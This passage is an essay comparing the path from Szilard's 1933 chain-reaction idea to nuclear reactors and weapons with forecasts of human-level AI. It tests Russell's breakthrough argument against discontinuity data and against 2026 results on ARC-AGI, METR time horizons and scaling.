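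Szilard also helped draft the letter that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939, warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. Roosevelt set up a committee, but the American programme expanded slowly. In Britain, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in 1940 that a small amount of pure uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, and British work later helped convince the Americans that a bomb was feasible. Jardine thinks the usual story, in which the bomb follows smoothly from Szilard's idea, is too simple for a project that involved so many people in several countries.

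Ordinary graphite contained traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons so readily that a small amount could stop the reaction. According to the Nuclear Museum, Szilard worked with suppliers to obtain purer graphite and designed the lattice, the regular arrangement of uranium within the graphite. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team at the University of Chicago brought *k* just above 1 in a pile of graphite and uranium, producing the first self-sustaining artificial chain reaction. They controlled it with rods that absorbed neutrons.

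A bomb needed fast neutrons and nearly pure fuel, and separating uranium-235 from uranium-238 required enormous factories. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and dropped another on Hiroshima three weeks later. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, puts Szilard's idea of a chain reaction five years before the discovery of fission, nine before the first reactor and twelve before the attack. Rutherford, however, had been speaking about a source of power, and a reactor first generated electricity in 1951, fourteen years after his death.

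| Event | Date | Time since the previous event | Time since Rutherford's speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutherford's speech | 11 September 1933 | – | – |
| Szilard's idea | 12 September to early October 1933 | 1 day to about 3 weeks | 1 day to about 3 weeks |
| Missing fact: uranium undergoes fission | December 1938 | About 5 years 3 months | 5 years 3 months |
| Szilard and Zinn detect neutrons from fission | 3 March 1939 | Under 3 months | About 5 years 6 months |
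| Proof: first self-sustaining chain reaction | 2 December 1942 | 3 years 9 months | About 9 years 3 months |
| First test of a bomb | 16 July 1945 | 2 years 7 months | 11 years 10 months |
| Use in war: Hiroshima | 6 August 1945 | 3 weeks | About 11 years 11 months |
| First electricity from a reactor | 1951 | About 6 years | About 18 years |

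## Whether one breakthrough could bring AI forward in the same way

Russell told the story of Szilard to make an argument about AI. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, an essay for the website Edge.org, was answering Brooks, who thought in terms of centuries. Russell replied that sometimes only hours separate an authority's statement that something is impossible from the idea that makes it possible. His argument can be set out in four steps:

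1. In September 1933 a leading expert said that nobody would ever get useful power from the atom.
2. Within a day, another physicist had the key idea for doing so.
3. An expert's denial is therefore weak evidence that an advance is far away.
4. So people should not wait for a reliable forecast before they prepare for superhuman AI.

The history is less neat than this, since Rutherford's fuller remarks concerned one method and Szilard may have needed three weeks. But three weeks is still very soon after an expert's "never", so the correction barely weakens the argument. It is harder to justify generalising from a single expert to experts in general.

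Suppose somebody gives an advance a 10% chance of coming within ten years and then hears an expert call it impossible. If experts call 90% of distant advances and 60% of near ones impossible, the chance falls only to about 7%. If they call 90% of distant advances but only 10% of near ones impossible, it falls to about 1%. The strength of the expert's denial as evidence therefore depends on how often experts dismiss near advances, and Szilard's story shows only that they sometimes do.

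### An uncertain date and a sudden arrival

The story can support the modest conclusion that dates are uncertain and nobody can rule out an early one. It can also seem to support the much stronger conclusion that superhuman AI may arrive suddenly, soon after the first sign of it.

Russell mostly drew the modest conclusion. After telling Ford the story in *Architects of Intelligence*, he said only that it felt "quite futile" to put a number on when the missing breakthroughs would arrive. In the Edge essay he wrote that a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal possibility of AI ending the world was enough, and that nobody had to prove it would happen. *Human Compatible* concludes that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy", particularly when so much is at stake.

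One counterexample can refute someone who claims to be certain, but it doesn't show that AI will probably come early, or that it will come without warning. When Russell told the story to Fortson, he added that twelve years had passed before Hiroshima, and he expected AI to advance steadily.

### The nine years between the idea and the reactor

The sixteen hours passed between a denial and an idea, but people have to prepare for machines, and those took much longer. The first reactor came nine years after Rutherford's "never", and the first electricity from a reactor came eighteen years after it, so a physicist who had said in September 1933 that atomic power was at least five years away would have been right.

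An alarmist can reply that hardly anyone could have used those nine years to prepare. Szilard's patent was secret, and the physicists he approached were not interested. Nobody had a fuel until the discovery of fission, and the first reactor ran less than four years after that. Most people learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima, as Yudkowsky points out in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*.

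Other inventions also took years to become useful. Rick Korzekwa collected examples in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* for AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, insisted that it was suitable only for infections on the surface of the body. The drug lay neglected for about a decade, until Howard Florey and Ernst Chain developed it for injection.

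Korzekwa also found that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, took 16 hours to carry 98 words and failed after about a month. Grace (2020) calculates in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a ship would have been faster for any message of more than about 1,400 words. If the first generally intelligent machine resembled that cable, people would see it work badly for some time before it worked well.

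Nuclear weapons are Korzekwa's clearest exception. Uranium and plutonium were so scarce, and the need so urgent, that the American bomb programme solved most of the practical problems before it tested anything, so the first bomb that worked was already a formidable weapon. One reader objected that the physics of critical mass would have ruled out a weak bomb anyway. Korzekwa answered that a trial version would have been larger and heavier rather than weaker, and too big for an aircraft to carry.

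### The predictions nobody retells

People remember Szilard's story because it ended in a surprise. If experts called 100 proposed technologies impossible and five of them arrived within ten years, writers would retell those five stories and forget the other 95. Somebody who knew only the five stories would conclude that experts are hopeless at such forecasts, although the experts were right about the next ten years in the other 95 cases.

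One can just as easily find experts who expected an advance that did not come. The best-known example is controlled fusion, which would produce power by joining light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that somebody would find a way to control fusion within two decades, but seventy years later no power station ran on it.

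Russell tells some similar stories about AI in *Human Compatible*. The field's first boom ended in the late 1960s, when early work on machine learning and translation failed to meet expectations. A 1973 report for the British government concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. A second boom, in the 1980s, ended the same way.

One of Korzekwa's readers thought the whole exercise was hopeless, because anyone who cites the Wright brothers to show that experts are too cautious can be countered with flying cars, which were predicted but haven't arrived.

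But there are other cases like Szilard's. Two years before he achieved powered flight, Wilbur Wright said it was fifty years away, and Yudkowsky adds that some respected intellectuals still called it impossible four years after he had flown. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are another example. Grace explains that physicists believed a successful 1957 theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, or −243°C. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, and within a year another ceramic did so above 90 kelvin.

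The superconductor case is in some ways a better example than Rutherford's. Rutherford was describing the limits of an experimental method, whereas the superconductor physicists had a Nobel Prize-winning theory and still drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Fermi, who gave the chain reaction a 10% chance, is a weaker example, though Yudkowsky also uses him. About one in ten of the things a person gives a 10% chance should happen, so this one event does not show that Fermi judged badly. It does show why Rabi wanted him to take 10% seriously.

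Slate Star Codex's review of *Human Compatible* begins with the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says that it is impossible. The review applies the rule to Russell only half seriously. The rule is little use for timelines, because Bhabha may well have been right that people could control fusion and was still badly wrong about when.

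The forgotten predictions barely weaken the modest conclusion, which requires only that experts sometimes miss an advance that is close, but they are a much bigger problem for any claim that an expert's denial is a sign that the advance is coming.

### One missing idea or several

Szilard's idea of September 1933 looks decisive in hindsight because we know what followed. Physicists still had to find a fuel, and then a material that would slow neutrons without absorbing too many, so even the standard example of a single breakthrough required several discoveries. Russell thought AI still needed several major breakthroughs.

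Russell's history of the field implied one breakthrough every five years, and even at that rate the chance of an early date fell steeply with the number still missing. As a more cautious illustration, suppose that each idea takes ten years to arrive on average and is equally likely to arrive in any year, however long people have been waiting. The chance that one idea arrives within *t* years is then

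1 − e^(−*t*/10),

where e is about 2.718. For ten years this gives 63%. It is more than half because a few very long waits raise the average.

Now suppose that four ideas are missing and researchers can find each only after they have the one before, as Szilard could not choose a material to slow neutrons until he knew the fuel. Writing *x* for *t*/10, the chance of having all four within *t* years is

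1 − e^(−*x*) × (1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6).

The terms in the brackets account for the cases in which none, one, two or three of the ideas have arrived. The chance is 2% for ten years, where *x* is 1, and 57% for forty years, where *x* is 4.

Researchers may instead be able to look for all four at once. Each then has a 63% chance of arriving within ten years, and the chance that all of them do is 0.63⁴, or 16%.

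| Ideas missing | How researchers find them | Average wait | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 10 years | 63% | 98% |
| 3 | In succession | 30 years | 8% | 76% |
| 4 | In succession | 40 years | 2% | 57% |
| 3 | In parallel | 18 years | 25% | 95% |
| 4 | In parallel | 21 years | 16% | 93% |

If one of the four successive ideas arrives today, the average wait falls from forty years to thirty. The chance of success within ten years rises fourfold, but only to 8%. If researchers work on all four in parallel, the same breakthrough shortens the average wait by less than three years, because they would usually still be waiting for the slowest of the others. One breakthrough on Szilard's scale could therefore be important and unexpected and still leave human-level AI a long way off.

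The calculation assumes that the count of missing ideas is correct, and the alarmists can recover much of their case by questioning it. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that four successive ideas are missing but gives a 10% chance to there being only one. Her estimate of the chance of success within ten years is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 63%, or about 8%. Nearly four-fifths of that comes from the possibility that only one idea is missing.

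Russell admitted that his list might leave something out, so the number of ideas needed could also be higher. But the forecaster gave a 2% chance of success with four ideas, so adding a fifth could lower the chance by at most 2 percentage points, whereas removing three would raise it by 61. Uncertainty about the count therefore tends to raise the chance of an early date, even if the average count stays the same.

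### Software and uranium

In one respect, the comparison with nuclear physics may favour the sceptics too much. After 1939 the Americans had to purify graphite and build enormous plants to separate uranium, whereas Grace (2015) points out that nobody has to build a factory to use a new algorithm. She adds that observers also expect jumps in AI because intelligent behaviour may have simple ingredients and because AI systems might speed up the writing of their own software. If enough computers already existed when researchers found the last idea they needed, a laboratory might turn it into a working system in months.

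The history of deep learning is less favourable to this view. Russell told Ford it was something of a surprise that researchers had had the tools for machine perception for decades without using them properly. The impressive results came about twenty years after the ideas, which is longer than the gap between Szilard's idea and Hiroshima. Chips and data had to accumulate before the ideas were much use, just as refined uranium had to accumulate before the bomb could be built.

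Once the chips and data existed, though, progress was fast enough to surprise the people behind it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Ford that computer vision researchers switched to the new networks within a couple of years of their first big success in 2012. In 2014 his own group had a program that wrote captions for photographs. He said that, if asked a year earlier, he would have said this couldn't be done within a year, so like Wilbur Wright he would have been wrong about his own work. But he did not take the surprise as evidence that human-level AI was close, because he thought real understanding of images and language still needed fundamental advances.

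Experiments that are easy to repeat may also give people more warning. Korzekwa compares the bomb with the laser, whose physical advantage over earlier light sources was at least as large as the bomb's over earlier explosives. The first laser was not very useful, he thinks because engineers could easily build another and did not need to get it right the first time. Software is even easier to revise, so its developers are likely to run weak versions before strong ones. They could move from weak to strong quickly, but outsiders would be able to look at the weak versions first.

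### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts tried to measure how often technologies move far ahead of their previous trend, since individual stories can't establish this. Its researchers looked for these jumps, called discontinuities, in 38 measures of progress, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They extended each past trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, then calculated how many years of progress at the old rate each new record represented.

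Superconductors show how the method works. The highest temperature at which any material superconducted had been rising by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987, a ceramic superconducted at about 57 kelvin above that trend. At the earlier rate, a rise that large would have taken about 140 years (57 divided by 0.41), so the researchers counted it as a 140-year discontinuity.

They called a discontinuity large if it amounted to at least a century of progress, and robust if Grace judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust, and another 53 produced smaller or less clear ones. The table gives some of the results from AI Impacts (2015), a page that its researchers kept updating until 2021.

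| Development | Measure | Years of progress in one step |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors in labelling images | No more than 10 |
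| Chess programs, 1984 to 2018 | Playing strength | No step of more than 10 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. Grace puts the average rate at about 0.1% per trend per year, or roughly a 1% chance in any decade. But these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the study.

The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps rather than choosing them at random, and Discover magazine reported that they offered between $50 and $500 for good examples. AI Impacts therefore regards its frequencies as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. But most of the discontinuities came after 1800 and some of the trends go back thousands of years, so an average over the whole period may understate the modern rate. Grace also warned that much of the data was unreliable, though she would have been surprised if corrections had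 changed the list of ten by more than three.

The result also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. One of Korzekwa's critics complained that a determined researcher can always find some measure on which progress looks smooth, and that price was not what made the bomb important. The complaint is fair for nuclear weapons. For AI, it means that a forecast of sudden progress has to specify whether it expects a jump in test scores, in the number of jobs machines can do or in the power they give their owners.

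Grace lists four features that may explain the jump in explosive power that nuclear weapons brought. The bomb used a newly discovered physical phenomenon, and it received enormous funding, about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. By the time anyone understood that it was possible, it was already worth attempting on a huge scale. It also depended on a threshold, the critical mass. AI research could plausibly attract similar funding, and a breakthrough could likewise be worth attempting on a huge scale by the time anyone understood that it was possible. But most of the bomb's advantage over TNT came from its new source of energy, which AI research does not have.

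Crossing a threshold can also produce a jump, even when no single idea does. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But aeroplanes could not fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the transatlantic speed record rose suddenly even though aeroplanes had improved gradually.

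Something similar could happen with AI. A program that does nine-tenths of a job may still need a person to do the rest, and an employer who wants to replace that person gains little until the program can do the last tenth. Steady progress could then cause an abrupt change in the workplace. But people could see such a change coming, unlike Szilard's idea, just as anyone who followed the range and speed of aeroplanes could have before 1919.

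Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of growth, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace made this comparison quickly and wanted somebody to check it. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI should lead people to expect faster progress afterwards, and the model of independent ten-year waits would be too pessimistic after the first idea arrived.

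The study counts jumps in performance, so it is better evidence about whether AI could arrive suddenly than about how uncertain the date is. Szilard had his idea in 1933, but explosives did not depart from their earlier trend until 1945. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image labelling with AlexNet, were both fairly smooth. However, two trends are a small sample, and the image labelling record before AlexNet covered only two years of competitions.

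### Signs that a field is one idea away

Nuclear physics was much closer to a reactor in January 1939 than in September 1933, and the differences suggest what to look for in AI. In 1933 Szilard could describe the element he wanted but had no good reason to favour any particular one. By January 1939 the main remaining question was whether uranium released enough neutrons, and an afternoon's experiment could largely answer it.

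Szilard worked almost alone in 1934, but by 1939 other people had begun to take the same step, and the groups in New York and Paris detected the neutrons within weeks of each other. Independent teams that race to do the same experiment probably agree on what is missing.

Korzekwa noticed something similar in other fields. Experts often disagreed about which method would work until one did, so disagreement alone doesn't show that success is far off. But they usually agreed on the outline of the problem and "mostly knew what they didn't know". Researchers argued about whether penicillin was stable and how well it worked in patients, but they did not dispute that the mould produced a substance that stopped bacteria growing. He conceded that flight might be a counterexample, since nearly everyone seems to have been confused about it in 1903.

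Basic science can show how much a breakthrough would matter without showing when it will come. One of Korzekwa's readers observed that the masses of uranium and the lighter elements were a far better guide to the scale of nuclear energy than the slow improvement of explosives. Physicists could have calculated the energy from those masses for years without learning how to release it.

A field is therefore probably one idea away if its researchers can say exactly what is missing, have working versions of everything else, and know how to test whether they have found it. AI in 2019 met only part of this description. Russell could describe the missing abilities and propose the chemistry textbook as a test for one of them. But he listed several, and nobody had a system that needed only one more. Researchers also disagreed about what the basic problem was. Sutton wanted to leave human knowledge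 out of the machine, Marcus wanted to build some of it in, and Chollet thought most of the field was measuring the wrong thing.

By these standards, AI in 2019 looked more like nuclear physics in 1934 than in 1939. That is a reason to doubt that human-level AI was imminent, but not a very strong one, because the signs can appear quickly. Nuclear physics had hardly any of them in November 1938 and nearly all of them by the following March.

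## Whether AI needed new ideas or more computing power

Russell and most sceptics thought in 2019 that existing methods would not produce human-level AI, however much computing power researchers gave them. Others, especially at OpenAI, thought those methods might achieve much more with more computing power. Russell, Chollet, Marcus and Etzioni all named things that machines could not yet do, so their views can be checked against later systems. The table shows whether machines could do these things in November 2026.

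| What machines could not do | Who said so | When | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn from ordinary language, well enough to pass a chemistry exam | Russell | 2018 | They pass such exams, after reading far more than one textbook |
| Build new concepts on old ones | Russell | 2018–2020 | They do so in puzzle games with fixed rules |
| Plan over long periods | Russell | 2018–2020 | They complete many computer tasks that take a person hours, but not reliably |
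| Manage their own thinking | Russell | 2018 | Partly |
| Make a serious attempt at ARC | Chollet | 2019 | They score up to 98% |
| Count and keep track of objects in a story | Marcus | January 2020 | GPT-4 answered his published examples in 2023 |
| Frame their own learning problems | Etzioni | February 2020 | Little sign of it |
| Drive as well as people | Etzioni | February 2020 | In some places |
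| Do the whole of a doctor's job | Etzioni | February 2020 | No, though they do well in written consultations |
| Hold a substantial conversation | Etzioni | February 2020 | Yes |

### Language

Etzioni called his four items canaries, after the birds that warned miners of gas, because he thought they would show that superintelligence was getting close. One was conversation. He had told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on bag because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa had no answer. Etzioni thought a machine that could not tell whether "it" meant the trophy or the bag was not close to taking over the world. The LessWrong post *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* reprints his article with objections, but agrees that human-level AI would not be far off once a machine could discuss a rich topic.

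Machines can now pass as human in a short conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people talk for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time, then say which was the human. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. The conversations were much shorter than the several hours in Kurzweil's bet, but Etzioni had thought a few minutes would be enough to expose a machine.

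Marcus tested GPT-2 by typing the start of a passage and letting it continue. In The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, he reported that it gave a total of five when one trophy was added to two, and 24 when four plates each held one cookie. It could guess that someone who grew up in Athens spoke Greek, but it said that someone from Mykonos spoke Creole and someone from Hamburg spoke English. LeCun dismissed the counting errors as a quirk of numbers. Marcus found similar errors with places, causes and simple logic, and GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a small test he had built.

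He concluded that predicting words was only one part of understanding them, and that the field should consider investing in different approaches. Sutskever, by contrast, had said that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding.

GPT-3 solved many of these problems later in 2020. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, then published new failures, but disclosed that they had chosen hard questions and dropped those that a game built on GPT-3 answered well. *My Bet* (2022), by Scott Alexander, the writer of Slate Star Codex, described a cycle in which each larger model solves the problems Marcus found in the previous one. GPT-4 fitted this pattern, answering all fifteen problems correctly in an informal test described in *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*.

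The questions had been on the web for years by then, so GPT-4's training data might have included them. One participant in the discussion reworded two of them and GPT-4 did just as well, but two questions are too few to show much. Marcus conceded that any given example was now more likely to get a correct answer. In the reply quoted in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he still saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who took a similar view, wrote that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or draft a legal brief except to show how well it could fake one. That soon stopped being true of language models. He added that a model without such blunders would not necessarily be close to AGI.

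Marcus's critics complain that he keeps changing the standard AI has to meet. One commenter on the GPT-4 test defended this, arguing that because nobody has an exact account of what makes human intelligence flexible, the only way to test a claim of general intelligence is to keep looking for important things the machine can't do. Another replied that if some class of problems were beyond these models, somebody should be able to build a test that they keep failing.

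Russell's chemistry exam has a clearer result. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) records a score of 4 out of 5 for GPT-4 on the Advanced Placement chemistry exam, which includes written problems and is taken by American pupils at the end of school. But Russell had wanted a machine to learn the subject from a textbook, and GPT-4 had been trained on an enormous amount of chemistry writing. He had also warned that a machine could pass an exam through correlations between words, as Noriko Arai's system did. Such correlations are a less convincing explanation for the newest models' results. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's flagship model of September 2026 has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which had no published answers to correlate with the questions.

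### Puzzles and games

Machine-learning methods scored effectively zero on ARC in 2019, and the test remained hard for AI for the next five years. The winner of a 2020 public contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations, much as Chollet had suggested. Language models did worse. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, reported scores of 0% for GPT-3 and about 5% for GPT-4o, a much stronger model from 2024.

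In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation. OpenAI had trained it on many of the public practice puzzles, which may have helped. ARC Prize has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents a puzzle.

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the coloured grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore and work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The best model at launch scored 0.5%, and six months later Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

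A harness is the ordinary software that connects a model to a test. It sends the model each new screen, carries out the model's move and controls what the model retains between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the hidden reasoning behind Astra's earlier moves, and condenses the record when it gets too long. The table gives Astra's score and the cost of the run at four of its six reasoning levels.

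| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Memory made more difference than reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already reported that retaining reasoning and condensing records tripled Sol's score.

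ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in it. The right figure for that comparison is 62.7%. The higher score may be fairer for comparing models with people, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

The results also bear on the last ability Russell listed as missing from AI, deciding what to think about and when to stop. In the Standard harness, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none. But its run at maximum effort did best and cost the least, probably because it chose better moves and so needed fewer. Astra can clearly make good use of extra reasoning, but in these runs people chose how much reasoning to allow.

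ARC Prize had also expected machines to need many more moves than people, even in games they eventually solved. Before the launch, it tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of moves among those who finished each level. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

This is the best evidence against the claim that machines cannot learn from little experience, but it takes into account only experience of the game itself. Chollet's definition of intelligence also gives a system less credit the more it knew beforehand, and Astra's training must have covered far more text than anyone could read.

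*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Vakde, describes a small network that learns from the ARC puzzles alone and solves 44% of a public set of the original 2019 puzzles. Vakde calls learning from few examples the most important problem in AI. By his standard, which excludes models with huge training sets, nobody has yet mastered even the 2019 puzzles.

Some of Astra's behaviour resembles the concept-building that Russell thought was missing. In a harness that let it write programs, it played a maze game with guards. On its own, it wrote a program for finding its way, then added the rules of combat, modelled the moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

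### Tasks that take hours

The best-known measure of longer work comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. If *h* is the horizon, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is roughly

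1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *b* is 1 and the horizon is four hours. The model then completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. For it to succeed 99% of the time, the tasks could take a person no more than about two and a half minutes. A long horizon is therefore compatible with poor reliability.

In METR's table of January 2026, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A later correction lowered recent values by up to a fifth, but the rise is still roughly fifty-fold. In May METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer with its current tasks.

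The early rise in AI time horizons was easier to achieve than it looks. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were about as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, so this finding is not a reason to discount the more recent gains.

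The tasks also have to be ones that METR can score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) was an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

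These failures are close to Etzioni's first canary. He pointed out that a learner driver decides what to practise, notices when the angle was wrong and remembers what the instructor said about the mirrors. He thought machines did only the last step, the calculation, after people had framed the problem. The LessWrong reply compared this limitation to Russell's point that machines could not invent higher-level actions. Astra does something similar within a game, but a researcher designing a test has to decide what is worth finding out, and the models METR tested could not do that well.

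Ordinary office work is also messier than METR's tasks. Russell told Woodson in 2020 that once machines understood language, people might rely on them as a chief executive relies on an assistant. When METR announced its time horizons in 2025, it said that models still could not reliably handle even remote executive assistance. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that models manage much shorter tasks there than forecasters infer from METR's chart. The length of task that models could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. This weakens predictions based on METR's chart, though the length was still growing.

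### Where the gains came from

The transformer, which nearly all language models since GPT-2 have used, dates from 2017. Earlier language networks mostly processed text one word at a time. A transformer can relate each word directly to the other words in the passage, and engineers can train it on many words at once, which makes it well suited to training on large numbers of chips.

In 2020 researchers learned how predictably it improves. Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes and found that their prediction error fell smoothly as computation increased. With the network size chosen well,

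error ∝ *C*^(−0.05),

where *C* is the computation used in training. Ten times as much computation lowers the error by about 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much. The law does not specify which abilities appear at a given level of error, but it gave companies a reason to expect that a larger model would be better. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, recalls that most people, himself included, were surprised that the increase did not bring diminishing returns.

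A model that predicts text well does not necessarily answer questions helpfully. OpenAI therefore had people compare a model's answers, trained a second model to predict their preferences, and used reinforcement learning to train the first to give answers the second rated highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Long Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model with more than a hundred times as many parameters.

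OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, announced in September 2024, to reason. The model writes out a long series of steps before answering, and training rewards the steps that lead to correct answers. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems, against 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 improved with both more of this training and more time to think, so the method gave researchers two new uses for computing power.

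Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. That probably explains much of the difference between AI's results on checkable tasks and on those that need judgement. Reinforcement learning may also explain the speed of recent progress. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year afterwards, and expects their growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that share fiftyfold without buying more chips, but once the share reaches 50%, it can at most double.

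### Old ideas at a larger scale, or new ones

Those who favour scaling can point out that most of the methods behind later systems existed when Russell's book came out. The transformer was two years old, as was a well-known paper on training machines from human preferences, and reinforcement learning was decades old. None of these methods had a separate component for common sense, concepts or planning, yet all three abilities improved together. This counts against Russell's view that more data and faster machines would not supply what was missing.

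ARC is the best evidence for the opposite reading. Language models grew enormously between GPT-3 and GPT-4o but gained only about 5 percentage points on ARC. Seven months after GPT-4o came out, o3 scored 75.7%. If GPT-4o used a hundred times as much computation as GPT-3, and each further hundredfold increase added another 5 points, reaching 75% would have taken 14 more such increases, or 10^28 times as much computation, which no company could ever afford. This calculation underestimates scaling, because scores on a test often stay near zero and then climb quickly. Even so, a change of method raised the score far more in seven months than growth had in several years.

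Reinforcement learning for reasoning resembles Szilard's idea of a chain reaction in one way, because another group soon reached the same result. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and described its method in January 2025. But Szilard's idea removed an obstacle that no amount of effort with protons could have overcome, whereas OpenAI combined two techniques that researchers already knew. The combination worked because language models had become good enough to produce some correct reasoning for the training to reward, so the same training would probably have done little for GPT-2.

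Neither side's expectations in 2019 fit the record very well. Scaling went much further than Russell expected, and progress didn't require any single idea as big as the nuclear chain reaction. But researchers had to find better ways to use computing power, and enlarging GPT-2 alone would probably not have produced the systems of 2026.

Recent progress at Anthropic fits this mixture. METR spent 11 weeks there and reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, though with great uncertainty. If so, better methods can now come partly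 from AI itself. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

### What still supports the sceptics

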